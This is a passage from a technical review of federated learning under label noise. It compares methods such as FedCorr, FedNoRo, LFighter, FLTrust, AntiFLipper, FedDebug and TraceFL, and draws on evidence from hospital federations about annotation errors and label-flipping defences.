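FedCorr first looks for noisy clients, then for wrong labels. A model trained on correct labels produces predictions that cluster tightly around one point per class, and wrong labels spread them out. Each client sends the server one number that measures this spread, and the server uses the totals over several rounds to divide the clients into clean and noisy groups. The noisy clients then take the examples with the highest loss and replace their labels with the global model's prediction, if it is confident enough. Next, the clean clients fine-tune the model, the noisy ones correct more labels, and all clients train with FedAvg. Unlike FedSO, FedCorr has to choose the right class, and a wrong correction adds a new error. It gained up to 19 points over FedAvg on Xu and colleagues' synthetic errors, but only two on Clothing1M, a set of clothing images from the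 web with an estimated 38% of labels wrong. In Peng and colleagues' test, where every client was noisy, it gained three points on CIFAR-10, and its results varied widely between runs.

FedNoRo addresses a weakness of methods that judge clients by their average loss. Wu and colleagues give the example of a cancer hospital in a federation where most patients are healthy. The shared model does badly on cancer cases, so this hospital has a high loss even if all its labels are right. FedNoRo therefore compares clients one class at a time. On brain scans, with wrong labels at 30% of clients, 99% of the clients it flagged did have wrong labels, compared with 57% when clients were flagged by average loss. Flagged clients then learn partly from the shared model's predictions instead of their labels, and the server reduces their weight, but never below 37% of its normal value. With correct labels,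 FedAvg reached an average recall of 69.3% on these scans. When 60% of the clients had mislabelled 50–70% of their scans, FedAvg fell to 54.8%, and FedNoRo reached 63.8%. Four earlier methods for wrong labels, including FedCorr, scored below FedAvg at every noise level. Some of FedNoRo's advantage comes from a correction for rare classes, which by itself raised FedAvg to 58.8%. FedNoRo did poorly in Peng and colleagues' test, probably in large part because there were no clean clients to find.

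FedRG checks individual labels without using the loss, because examples of rare classes can have a high loss even when their labels are right. The clients first train a network without labels, and each then groups images that look alike into clusters. For each class, the client finds the clusters that usually contain images with that label. If most images labelled "cat" are in one cluster and a particular "cat" is in another, its label is suspect. The client also learns its own transition matrix to reduce the effect of suspect labels. With ten clients, very uneven data (α = 0.1) and 40% noise, FedRG reached 60–65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 34–44% for FedAvg. It was the best of the methods compared with FedSO in four of Peng and colleagues' five tests. But its network still trains on the recorded labels, and on CIFAR-10N its accuracy fell from a peak of 81.8% to 78.1%.

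### Federations with few clean clients

Amgain, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise*, argue that methods such as FedCorr and FedNoRo need enough clean clients to train a reliable global model, which then guides the noisy ones. If most clients are noisy, the global model learns their errors and passes them back. Amgain and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them per round, using Xu and colleagues' scheme with τ = 0.5. The last column is their own method, which compares neighbouring images:

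| Noisy clients | Wrong labels overall | FedAvg | FedNoRo | FedCorr | Neighbour method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47% | 64.1 | 77.4 | 80.0 | 79.3 |
| 85% | 57% | 53.7 | 69.1 | 71.2 | 73.9 |
| 100% | 68% | 41.9 | 47.5 | 47.6 | 64.9 |

FedCorr did slightly better than the neighbour method when 30% of the clients were clean, but with no clean clients it was only six points above FedAvg. Even then the labels contained plenty of information, since about a third were right and each wrong class had only 7 or 8% of the labels.

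The neighbour method relies on a network pretrained without labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each image in a training batch, the client uses this network to find the four most similar images. The client then adds a loss term that pulls the features of these five images together in its own model. Wrong labels cannot affect which images count as neighbours, so the method needs no clean clients.

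Much of the neighbour method's gain may come from ImageNet pretraining, which the competing methods did not use. In a separate test with a larger network and 70% noisy clients, the neighbour method scored 72.8%. Plain FedAvg scored 75.4% when it started from the pretrained network and 60.4% when it did not.

With human labels, the neighbour method's advantage nearly disappeared. On CIFAR-10N, it scored 74.5%, compared with 74.2% for symmetric cross-entropy. FedNoRo reached 69.9% and FedAvg 64.4%, whereas FedAvg had scored higher than FedNoRo in Peng and colleagues' test. The clients were smaller here and only a tenth of them took part in each round, so FedNoRo's ranking seems to depend on the set-up. Amgain and colleagues also reported accuracy from the best round, but this tends to favour FedAvg, so it is unlikely to explain the reversal.

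Every annotator makes some mistakes, so a federation could plausibly have no clean clients. An average noise level of 75% is much less plausible for honest work, since workers paid a few cents for every ten blurry images mislabelled only 18% of the images.

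## Evidence from real annotations and working federations

Several groups of hospitals have trained shared models on their own patients' scans and reported problems with the labels. Many of these projects involve segmentation, in which an annotator outlines a structure such as a tumour and the model learns to draw such outlines. Each voxel (a small cube of the scan) has its own label, so an outline drawn slightly too wide mislabels a layer of voxels around the edge.

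The usual score for segmentation is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. If two annotators each mark 100 voxels and share 80, the score is 0.8.

### How much annotators disagree

Roth, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning for Breast Density Classification*, trained a model at seven clinical institutions to sort mammograms into four categories, from fatty to extremely dense. The labels came from the original radiologists' reports. Earlier studies cited in the paper found such grades rather inconsistent. In one, individual radiologists called between 6.3% and 84.5% of mammograms dense, though differences between their patients may explain part of this range. In another, radiologists who graded the same mammogram twice, 3 to 24 months apart, gave the same grade less than 80% of the time.

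The second finding implies a minimum error rate. If every mammogram has one true category, at least one of two differing grades must be wrong. Grades differed for more than a fifth of the mammograms, so more than 10% of the grades were wrong. The real figure could be much higher, because a radiologist can make the same mistake twice.

Three other projects give figures for different tasks. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) used data from 71 sites on six continents to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) describes a competition that tested models for the same task at hospitals from that network. In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025) connected eight German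 hospitals to locate anatomical points around the heart's aortic valve on CT scans.

| Task | Who was compared | Agreement or disagreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast density | 34 community radiologists | Kappa 0.58 | Cited by Roth and colleagues |
| Breast density | Four observers | Weighted kappa 0.77 | Cited by Roth and colleagues |
| Glioblastoma outline | One annotator, repeatedly | 20% variability | Cited by Pati and colleagues |
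| Glioblastoma outline | Different annotators | 28% variability | Cited by Pati and colleagues |
| Glioblastoma regions | Different annotators | Dice about 0.83 | Cited by *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* |
| Points near the aortic valve | Annotators at the participating hospitals | 2.6 mm from the mean position, on average | Measured by Tölle and colleagues |

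Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The weighted version gives partial credit for near misses.

Once a model matches the labels as well as annotators match each other, its score against those labels is a poor guide to whether it is still improving. A preliminary glioblastoma model trained on 2,471 cases already performed within the range of annotator disagreement, and expanding the data to 6,314 cases brought no significant improvement on scans from hospitals outside the federation. One of Tölle and colleagues' federated models came within 2.5 mm of the annotators' mean position on a public dataset, slightly closer than the average annotator.

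### When hospitals follow different rules

Some of the disagreement is systematic. The hospitals in the heart project all received the same written protocol, and each annotator marked 20 scans from the public dataset. Two hospitals still placed one of the points in consistently different positions.

In a more extreme case from the breast-density project, radiologists at one institution almost never used the second-lowest density category because of their clinical protocol. The final global model had a kappa of 0.09 there, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 at the other six sites. A version of the model that this site selected using its own validation scans reached 0.77. The protocol is probably one reason for the gap, but the site also had the smallest training set and some three-dimensional mammograms.

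Roth and colleagues judged the global model unacceptable at every site, so they let each institution keep whichever version did best on its own validation data. Average kappa was then 0.68, versus 0.64 for models the institutions trained alone, and further local training improved the result at all but one site. However, a model tested against a site's own labels scores higher for following that site's labeling rules, whether or not those rules are good.

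Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Federated Learning in Radiology*, trained a model at six German university hospitals to outline three signs of lung disease. Annotators at three hospitals drew the outlines by hand, while those at the other three corrected outlines drawn by software. The corrected outlines contained more separate fragments.

The researchers trained one shared model for each group and one for all six hospitals. Each hospital then combined the shared model with a model trained on its own data. The average Dice score was 0.47 for the hand-drawn group and 0.41 for the other. With all six hospitals it was 0.44, midway between the two, so doubling the number of hospitals did not visibly improve the average. The confidence intervals overlap and the hospitals used different scanners, so the annotation method may not be the only reason for the difference between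 the groups.

Simulated random label flips would not reproduce these differences, because a local rule affects the same kind of case every time. A hospital's labels, scanners and patients also all differ from those of other hospitals at once.

### A benchmark built from real annotation errors

A working federation usually has only one set of labels, so its operators cannot compare training with and without the errors. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using six public datasets that have several annotations per image. In five, several people outlined the same structures, and the researchers used one person's outline as the noisy label and a consensus of the annotators as the clean one. In the sixth, a set of breast MRI scans, software drew the noisy outlines and experts drew the clean ones.

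The annotations contained three kinds of error. Annotators drew boundaries in different places, missed structures or marked extra ones, and confused one class of tissue with another. Only the retinal photographs had essentially one kind of error, and the prostate images had all three.

The next table gives Dice scores from 0 to 100, all measured against the clean outlines. Besides FedCorr, it includes FedSelect and IOP-FL, two other methods meant to handle wrong labels or differences between clients.

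| Images | Main errors | FedAvg, clean labels | FedAvg, noisy labels | FedSelect, noisy labels | Best method, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules (CT) | Boundaries; missed or extra structures | 56.4 | 49.5 | 50.3 | IOP-FL, 50.5 |
| Retinal photographs | Boundaries | 93.2 | 86.1 | 86.2 | IOP-FL, 86.5 |
| Prostate tissue (microscope) | All three kinds | 32.1 | 30.6 | 30.9 | FedCorr, 35.0 |
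| Mouse tumours (CT) | Boundaries; missed or extra structures | 92.5 | 90.5 | 90.7 | FedSelect, 90.7 |
| Tumours (MRI) | Boundaries; missed or extra structures | 81.2 | 74.8 | 76.7 | IOP-FL, 77.6 |
| Breast tumours (MRI) | Mostly missed or extra structures | 68.3 | 63.1 | 67.8 | IOP-FL, 69.3 |

Plain averaging lost 1.5 to 7 points, less than on CIFAR-10N, where FedAvg finished 14 points behind the best method. A misplaced boundary leaves most voxels correctly labelled, while a wrong label on a photograph applies to the whole picture.

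The experimenters divided each dataset among three to five clients and tested four scenarios. All labels were clean, all were noisy, half were noisy at every client, or about half the clients had only noisy labels. These are the average Dice scores over the six datasets:

| Method | Approach | All clean | Half noisy at every client | Some clients fully noisy | All noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
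| FedAvg | Plain averaging | 70.6 | 69.6 | 67.6 | 65.8 |
| FedSelect | Selects useful training examples and weights clients | 72.1 | 70.7 | 68.6 | 67.1 |
| IOP-FL | Adapts the model to each client | 71.3 | 70.9 | 68.0 | 66.8 |
| FedCorr | Replaces suspect labels | 66.9 | 67.9 | 66.2 | 64.2 |
| FedA3I | Groups clients by whether they draw outlines too large or too small | 67.0 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 63.6 |

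Noisy labels did more harm when they were concentrated at some clients than when they were spread over all clients. The two scenarios are not strictly comparable, though, because the share of noisy labels in the concentrated scenario ranged from 29% to 74% across datasets.

FedSelect ranked first overall. It estimates the importance of each example from how its loss changes during training, using a small part of the client's own data as a check. In the chosen settings, it trained on three-quarters of the examples. But its lead over FedAvg was only 1 to 1.5 points, and was just as large with clean labels as with noisy ones. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from better training in general rather than from handling wrong labels.

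Statistical tests on individual scans gave similar results. FedSelect did not significantly improve Dice over FedAvg, although it was significantly better at finding the right number of structures in the right places. IOP-FL improved Dice significantly, but by an average of only 0.3 points per scan. The experimenters also tuned the specialised methods using average validation scores on these six datasets, which hospitals without clean labels could not do.

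The paper turns its rankings into a guide for choosing a method:

| Main concern | All clean | Half noisy at every client | Some clients fully noisy | All noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | FedSelect | FedAvg | FedSelect | FedAvg |
| Missed or extra structures | FedSelect | IOP-FL | FedSelect | FedSelect |
| Confused classes | FedSelect | FedCorr | FedAvg | FedSelect |
| General overlap (Dice) | FedSelect | IOP-FL | FedSelect | FedSelect |

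FedSelect ranks first in every row when results are averaged over the scenarios. The row for confused classes is the least reliable, because it depends entirely on the prostate images, on which even the annotators agreed poorly. The recommendation of FedCorr in that row is especially doubtful, because FedCorr confused 29.3% of voxels on average in that scenario, more than any of the other four methods.

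This benchmark uses real annotation errors, but most of the sites are artificial. In four of the six datasets, the experimenters picked an annotator at random for each image, so every client received a mix of annotators' labelling habits. Only the MRI tumour dataset was divided by annotator.

### Label problems that surfaced late

In the glioblastoma federation, the researchers monitored the model's score on validation scans at each site. Large annotation errors lowered the overall score, so the researchers caught and corrected them during training. They found subtler errors only after training, when they looked for sites with unusually low scores. One was Site 48, where the scores were low and erratic. The site shared a small sample of its scans, and the outlines on them were wrong.

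The federation's average score had kept rising despite these errors, which Pati and colleagues present as evidence that federated learning is robust to poor data. This evidence is weak because Site 48 had only 46 of the 6,314 cases (0.7%). The researchers suggest that the site was too small to matter, and acknowledge that nobody knows how much better the model would have been with the faulty data corrected or removed. Finding out would require another training run with better labels.

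The low score at Site 48 is also ambiguous because the site's validation labels may have been wrong too. If they were, the score was low partly because the model had not learned the site's mistakes.

The researchers in the lung project could not look at the hospitals' scans either, and they discovered some annotation inconsistencies only because the model performed poorly at particular hospitals. A mistake that every hospital makes would not show up this way, because no hospital would stand out. Automated checks covered properties such as image dimensions and the number of labels, but people had to inspect the data by hand to find invalid samples that the checks had missed.

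Tölle and colleagues found a way to inspect labels without seeing the scans. The hospitals shared the coordinates of the marked points, and the researchers aligned them and plotted their relative positions. The plot exposed accidental label flips, in which someone had swapped the upper and lower points of the membranous septum, a thin wall inside the heart. The trained model made no such swaps, which is what we would expect from the majority argument if most of the labels were right. The method works because hearts have similar geometry, but it can't check a label such as "dense", which has no position to plot.

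Pati and colleagues put much of their effort into preventing labeling errors. They wrote an annotation protocol with pictures of common mistakes, held training sessions and supplied software that drew a first outline for neuroradiologists to correct. In a survey after the project, 96% of sites called the documentation on preparing the data essential. Using the same software across sites should make the labels more consistent, but it could also spread one mistake to many hospitals if the annotators overlook it.

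### Errors in the reference labels

The brain-tumour competition provides a rare count of mistakes in hospital annotations. The organisers tested 41 models at 32 institutions. Sixteen institutions later shared 1,201 of the test cases. One of the organisers inspected these and found major annotation errors in 125 (10.4%), with a median of five per site. Some outlines were empty or extremely noisy. In 43 cases, annotators had marked blood as active tumour, probably because both look bright on one type of scan.

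These labels were used to test models, not to train them, so the count does not directly measure the error rate in federated training data. But the same confusion between blood and tumour appeared in the competition's training set. Excluding the faulty test cases hardly changed the results, and *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* suggests this shared mistake as a possible reason. A model that has learned to mark blood as tumour will match a test label with the same error.

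Experts can judge a model without reference labels by comparing its outlines with human-drawn ones, without knowing which are which. Pati and colleagues cite a study in which 20 neuroradiologists did this for 100 new cases. On average, they preferred the outlines from a model trained on 641 cases from eight sites to those drawn by trained operators. The model had apparently averaged out some of its annotators' individual errors. This test still relies on expert opinion, so it would not reveal a mistake that most experts share.

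### Reports of deliberate flipping

None of the four hospital federations reports a deliberate attack. Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues list "malicious data" among their problems, but the remedy was to search for invalid samples by hand, so the term seems to mean faulty data. Pati and colleagues mention poisoned updates as a threat but describe no case. Their sites trusted each other and used encrypted connections, and the server ran on secure hardware, but none of this would stop a hospital from sending an update trained on false labels. Tölle and colleagues assume that all participants are honest.

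This lack of reports is weak evidence that label flipping does not happen. The errors at Site 48 went unnoticed through all 73 rounds of training, even though nobody tried to hide them. A site that flipped a single class might cause a smaller drop in its score. Operators who found wrong labels would also need evidence beyond the labels themselves to establish intent.

If attackers had flipped labels in all four federations, and each federation had a one-in-five chance of noticing and reporting it, the chance of no report would still be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

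Hospitals that can be held responsible for their data are also unlikely to corrupt it on purpose, so their experience reveals little about an app that anyone can install. A phone keyboard also has no second label to compare with what a person typed, and secure aggregation may hide each phone's update.

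## Tests of finding the client behind a misprediction

Pati and colleagues could confirm the annotation errors at Site 48 only after the site shared some scans. A server that never sees the clients' data has to rely on their updates, sometimes along with a little clean data of its own or figures that the clients report. Most detection methods look for clients with unusual updates. Two debugging tools, FedDebug and TraceFL, try to identify the client responsible for a fault or for a particular prediction.

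### Clustering the output layer

A client that relabels dogs as cats mainly changes the output-layer weights for those two classes. Tolpegin and colleagues used this to separate attackers from honest clients. From each update after the tenth round, they kept only the changes to the weights of the source class, which is dogs in this example. They put these changes on a common scale and plotted each update as a point in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The malicious clients' points formed a visibly separate group on both image datasets when 2% to 20% of clients were malicious.

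Tolpegin and colleagues judged the separation between malicious and honest updates by eye, so their test gives no rate of false accusations. The data were also spread evenly across clients, which makes honest updates look alike. A server that doesn't know the source class has to make one plot for each class.

LFighter automates the decision. The paper that introduced it, *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, also measured how well a flip hides in a large network. One client trained a network of about 11 million parameters twice, first with correct labels and then with its cats relabelled as dogs. These are the angles between the two resulting gradients:

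| Part of the gradient | Angle |
|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.4° |
| Output layer | 69° |
| Source and target classes only | 115° |
| Other classes in the output layer | 18° |

Over the whole network, the two gradients are almost identical. For the two affected classes, they point in largely opposite directions. LFighter therefore works as follows in each round:

1. The server adds up the size of the clients' gradients for each class in the output layer. It takes the two classes with the largest totals as the likely source and target.
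2. It sorts the clients into two clusters by their gradients for those two classes.
3. For each client, it finds the widest angle to any other client in the same cluster, and it averages these angles over the cluster.
4. It multiplies the average by the cluster's share of the clients and discards the cluster with the lower score.

Suppose 14 honest clients have an average widest angle of 90° and six attackers have one of 30°. The scores are 0.7 × 90 = 63 and 0.3 × 30 = 9, so the server drops the attackers. If the clusters are equally large, the server drops the tighter one, on the assumption that attackers resemble each other more than honest clients do.

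The server discards a cluster even when every client is honest. This does little harm if the clients have similar data, but it probably explains why LFighter lost 8 points of accuracy in the most uneven data split that Peng, Li and colleagues tested, even though no labels were wrong.

Two papers report different results for LFighter on moderately uneven data. In the LFighter paper's tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, the method withstood attacks by up to half of them. *AntiFLipper* used the same dataset, type of network, number of clients and degree of unevenness, with 40% of the clients malicious, and LFighter found only 46% of the attackers. However, the attackers in the first tests flipped dogs to cats, while those in the later tests swapped all ten classes in pairs. A method that examines only two classes covers a fifth of such an attack, which may not be enough to tell malicious clients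 from honest ones on uneven data.

When each client holds only one class, two clusters are not enough. The LFighter paper tested this with 100 clients, ten of which held only 7s. Four of those ten relabelled their 7s as 1s, and their gradients were close to those of honest clients that held real 1s. The paper therefore switches to a method that infers the number of clusters from the data, compares clusters that push the model toward the same class, and discards the smaller. It also discards any client that fits no cluster, to catch a lone attacker. An honest client that is the only holder of a rare class would probably be discarded too.

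FoolsGold, an older method, uses only the similarity between clients' updates, reducing the influence of clients whose updates are alike. When digit images were spread evenly across clients, the honest clients' updates were so similar that FoolsGold reduced their influence instead of the attackers'. The attack succeeded almost every time, far more often than with plain averaging.

### A small trusted dataset

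FLTrust compares each client with the server's own training rather than with other clients. The server keeps a small set of correctly labelled examples, called a root set. In each round it trains on the root set and obtains a trusted update $\Delta_0$. Client *k*'s update $\Delta_k$ then receives a trust score

$$s_k=\max\bigl(0,\cos(\Delta_k,\Delta_0)\bigr),$$

which is 1 if the two updates point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles or opposed. The server shortens or stretches every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages the results, weighted by trust. The number of examples at a client no longer counts.

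Perifanis and Pavlidis tested FLTrust on their sketch federation with a root set of 1,000 sketches left over from the central training. They used the same malicious clients as under FedAvg:

| Malicious clients | Mean trust, honest | Mean trust, malicious | Malicious weight, FedAvg | Malicious weight, FLTrust | Attack success, FedAvg | Attack success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 9.8% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
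| 3 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 34.3% | 19.0% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 50.1% | 39.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | – | 0.23 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

With three malicious clients, FLTrust reduced the attack success rate from 12.6% to 0.8%, close to the 0.6% of a model without an attack, and did not lower overall accuracy. When all ten clients flipped the labels on their circles, FLTrust only delayed the attack, whose success rate passed 80% in round 9 instead of round 7. Most of each client's labels were still correct, so every update matched the trusted one in most directions.

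FLTrust contained the attack without identifying anyone. All ten clients had a positive trust score in every round, so the server never excluded one. A client's trust score is also a poor measure of the damage it does. The single malicious client mislabelled 31 of its roughly 1,200 sketches, which had no effect on the model, yet its score was as low as those of the three clients that did cause harm. Its own mix of sketches may partly explain the low score.

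The root set is the main obstacle. Perifanis and Pavlidis had one because they had trained the model centrally first, which companies often do. A group of hospitals would need scans that someone is allowed to share, with labels that everyone accepts. If the experts who label the root set make the same mistakes as the clients, the mistaken clients will look trustworthy.

### Accuracy reports from the clients

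A server without clean data can ask each client how often the global model's predictions match its labels. A client with flipped labels should report a low accuracy, but so will an honest client with many difficult examples. *AntiFLipper* corrects for this by having each client report its number of examples and of correct predictions for every class. The server combines the reports into an estimate $\hat A_c$ of the model's accuracy on each class *c*. If $\pi_{kc}$ is the share of client *k*'s labels in class *c* and $a_k$ is its reported accuracy, the client's residual is

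$$r_k=a_k-\sum_c\pi_{kc}\hat A_c.$$

If the model recognises 90% of cars and 50% of cats, an honest client with 80% cats should report an accuracy of about 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58%, and one with 80% cars should report about 82%. Both have a residual (reported minus expected accuracy) near zero. A client with 80% cats that swaps the two labels appears to have 80% cars, so its expected accuracy is 82%. If only 5% of the predictions match its labels, its residual is −77 points.

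The server also compares the direction of each client's output-layer change with the median of all the clients' changes. It lowers its trust in clients that do badly on either test and gives them flags. The server can exclude a client that has six flags, but it can exclude no more than 40% of all clients.

On moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data, with 8 of 20 clients flipping all their labels, the model trained with AntiFLipper reached 72.0% accuracy. The best of six other methods, FLTrust with 100 clean images, reached 69.2%, and plain averaging reached 44.2%. AntiFLipper excluded all eight attackers, by round 15 on average, and did not exclude any honest clients.

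That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the server could exclude at most eight clients, which was also the number of attackers. Once it had excluded them all, it could not exclude any honest clients. When fewer clients were malicious, it still found all of them but sometimes excluded one or two honest ones as well. The accuracy reports added nothing in the main test, where the check on the direction of updates reached 72.2% by itself.

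The correction for class mix matters much more on very uneven data (α = 0.1). In runs without attackers, a version of the method that used the raw accuracies excluded 18.3 of the 20 honest clients on average, and the model's accuracy fell to 16.3%. With the residual, the server excluded none. Over three runs at this setting, it also found 23 of 24 attackers when they reported honestly on their flipped labels, but only one of 24 when they falsified their reports, and the model then did no better than under plain averaging. Only a few clients hold each class in such data, so the attackers' own reports largely determine the accuracy that the server expects for the classes they hold.

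*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which the server watches how each client's reported loss changes over time. In the paper's test, a client began to manipulate its reports after a warm-up period, and sudden spikes in its loss revealed the manipulation. A hospital that has mislabelled the same tissue since the first round might show no spike.

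### FedDebug

*FedDebug* adapts software debugging to federated learning. The server stores every client's model and reported figures from each round, so a developer who notices rising losses can step back through past rounds without stopping the live training. In the paper's tests, this recording added about 1.2% to the time a round takes. Once the developer has found the round in which the trouble began, the tool searches for the faulty client:

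1. The server generates random images. It has no real test data, and these images need no labels.
2. It keeps ten images on which several clients' models make the same prediction, choosing a different group of agreeing clients each time.
3. It runs each image through every client's model and records which neurons are active, meaning that their output exceeds 0.003.
4. It leaves out one client at a time and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining models.
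5. The group with the most neurons in common counts as healthy, and the client left out of it counts as faulty.

Suppose four clients' active neurons on one image are {1, 2, 3, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 6}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 4, 7}. If the fourth client is left out, the other three share neurons 1, 2 and 3. Leaving out any other client leaves only neuron 1 in common, so the tool flags the fourth.

The developer can then remove the client. The server recomputes that round's global model without that client, resumes training from there, and by default bars the client from later rounds.

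In the paper's main tests, FedDebug found a single faulty client among 10, 30 or 50 every time, in 36 combinations of dataset, network and data split. The search took about 2% of a round's training time. These were easy cases, because all of the faulty client's labels had been changed. At a noise rate of 0.4, FedDebug's accuracy in finding the client fell to about 58% with one type of network and 87.5% with another.

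To find several faulty clients, the developer repeats the search and removes one client each time. With two to seven faulty clients, average accuracy was 90.3%, but for one type of network with 50 clients it was between 50% and 80%. Each search selects a client, so the developer needs other evidence to decide when to stop.

### TraceFL

Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, who had already written FedDebug, started from a single prediction instead of a whole model in *TraceFL* (2023). TraceFL uses the fact that every weight in the global model is an average of the clients' weights, so the server can split each neuron's input exactly into one part per client.

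First, the server runs the input through the global model and records the output of every neuron. It then computes the gradient of the prediction with respect to each neuron's output, which shows how much the prediction would change if that output changed slightly. Neurons with a large gradient affect this prediction most.

Next, the server divides each neuron's input among the clients. Let $z^i$ be the signals arriving from the previous layer of the global model, $w_k^i$ client *k*'s weights for the neuron, and $p_k$ its share of all training examples. Its part is $p_k\sum_i w_k^i z^i$. Here is one neuron with incoming signals of 2 and 1:

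| Client | Share of data | Weights | Weights × signals | Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0, 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.5, 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The averaged weights are 0.46 and 0.38. They give 0.46 × 2 + 0.38 × 1 = 1.3, which equals the sum of the three parts. If the neuron's gradient is 0.4, client A receives 0.4 and client B receives 0.12 for this neuron.

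Finally, the server adds up each client's results over all neurons:

$$T_k=\sum_j\beta_j\,c_j\,p_k\sum_i w_{k,j}^i\,z_j^i,$$

where $c_j$ is the gradient for neuron *j*, and $\beta_j$ gives more weight to later layers. A softmax turns the totals into scores that add up to 1, and the client with the highest score counts as the most responsible. The signals have to come from the global model. If the server ran the image through each client's model separately, every layer would receive different signals and the parts would no longer add up.

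### Stroma labelled as fat

Gill and colleagues illustrate TraceFL with ten hospitals, H0 to H9, that train a model to classify images of colon tissue. The global model correctly identifies one image as mucus and another as cancer-associated stroma, the supporting tissue around a tumour. TraceFL ranks H2 first for the mucus image and H6 first for the stroma image, the hospitals that had trained on such tissue. H1 had neither type, and its scores are 0.02 and 0.01.

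A separate test made one hospital a faulty client by relabelling its stroma images as adipose tissue (fat), as might happen after a misdiagnosis. A new stroma image that the global model misclassifies as fat activates neurons that respond to stroma. At an honest hospital with both tissues, the weights from those neurons raise the score for "stroma" and lower the score for "fat". The faulty hospital has trained on stroma images labelled "fat", so its weights from the same neurons favour "fat", and its contribution to the "fat" score should be large. A hospital with many correctly labelled fat images also raises that score, but mostly through neurons that this image barely activates.

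The tool put the faulty client first in every test on colon images. Over 18 combinations of dataset and data split, each with one faulty client among ten, its average accuracy was 99.3%. Six of the combinations used text, which FedDebug cannot handle. On the other 12, TraceFL scored 100%, and FedDebug averaged about 32%:

| Images | FedDebug, α = 0.3 | FedDebug, α = 0.7 | FedDebug, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
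| Abdominal CT | 0% | 21.5% | 44.4% |
| Colon tissue | 0% | 54.7% | 68.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.0% | 11.3% | 22.0% |
| MNIST | 14.0% | 86.0% | 36.0% |

### From 100% to 32%

Several differences between the tests can explain why FedDebug did so much worse than in its own paper.

The comparison used a weaker fault than the original tests, flipping one class of the faulty client's labels instead of changing them all. If that client held ten classes in equal numbers, only a tenth of its labels would be wrong. FedDebug had already become unreliable for one network at a noise rate of 0.4.

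The honest clients also differed more from one another in the comparison than in the original tests. The original "non-IID" data gave clients different amounts of data but a random mix of classes, while the comparison gave them different mixes. At α = 0.3, a client may hold mostly one or two classes, so its neurons will respond differently from other clients' even if all its labels are correct. FedDebug averaged 8.5% at this setting, slightly worse than picking one of the ten clients at random. It scored 0% on both kinds of medical image, meaning it picked an honest client every time.

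FedDebug checks how a model behaves on random noise, where a client that confuses only stroma with fat may look normal. TraceFL starts from an image that the global model got wrong, which is already a strong clue about the fault. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that FedDebug debugs models rather than predictions, and their comparison shows that a wrong prediction is a useful starting point when one is available. FedDebug does not need one, and it works well when a client's labels are all wrong and the clients hold similar data.

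### When the top-ranked client is innocent

TraceFL measures how much each client contributed to a prediction, not whether the client was at fault. In the tests on correct predictions, Gill and colleagues counted an answer as right if the top-ranked client held training data with the predicted label. Average accuracy was 99.1%, but the standard is lenient. If six of ten clients hold some images of mucus, a client picked at random would count as right 60% of the time for a mucus prediction.

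The misprediction tests are stricter because only one client was faulty, but the experimenters planted a faulty client in every test. A model also makes mistakes that no wrong label caused, and TraceFL ranks a client first for those too. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment, the clean model classified 200 of 1,000 test images of dogs as cats. When 10% of the clients attacked, the model classified about 60 fewer dogs correctly. Even if it labelled all 60 as cats, 200 of the 260 errors, or 77%, would have happened without the attack. A developer who traced every such error and removed the top-ranked client would mostly be acting on mistakes that the attack didn't cause.

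An honest client can also rank above the faulty one because it holds more data. Suppose a faulty hospital holds 10% of the data, and its weights give a stroma image a score of 3 for "fat". An honest hospital with 40% of the data gives it a score of 1. Weighted by data share, their contributions to the last layer are 0.3 and 0.4, so the honest hospital ranks first. A developer could compare contributions per training example as well as in total.

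The tool can also identify only those clients that took part in the round that produced the model. Gill and colleagues tested it with up to 1,000 clients, but only ten to 50 took part in each round, so the tool never had to choose among more than 50. If a client with wrong labels took part five rounds ago, its effect is in the global model that every current client started from. The server would then attribute the misprediction to current clients that had only inherited the error.

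Nearly all these methods risk mistaking honest clients with rare data for malicious ones. *SecureFed* (2025) relies on malicious clients' gradients diverging from the rest, and the paper acknowledges that this is less reliable when all the clients diverge strongly. In *AntiFLipper*'s main comparison, the version of FLTrust that reached 69.2% accuracy gave zero weight to 44% of the honest clients, although the data were only moderately uneven. Without the clients that hold rare data, the global model can still score well on a test set of common classes, but it would do worse for patients with rare diseases.

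### Updates that the server cannot see

LFighter, FLTrust, FedDebug and TraceFL all need each client's update or model, which secure aggregation hides from the server. In the usual design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients have updates of 3 and 5 and agree on 40, the server receives 43 and −35. Neither number alone reveals a client's update, but their sum is still the correct 8.

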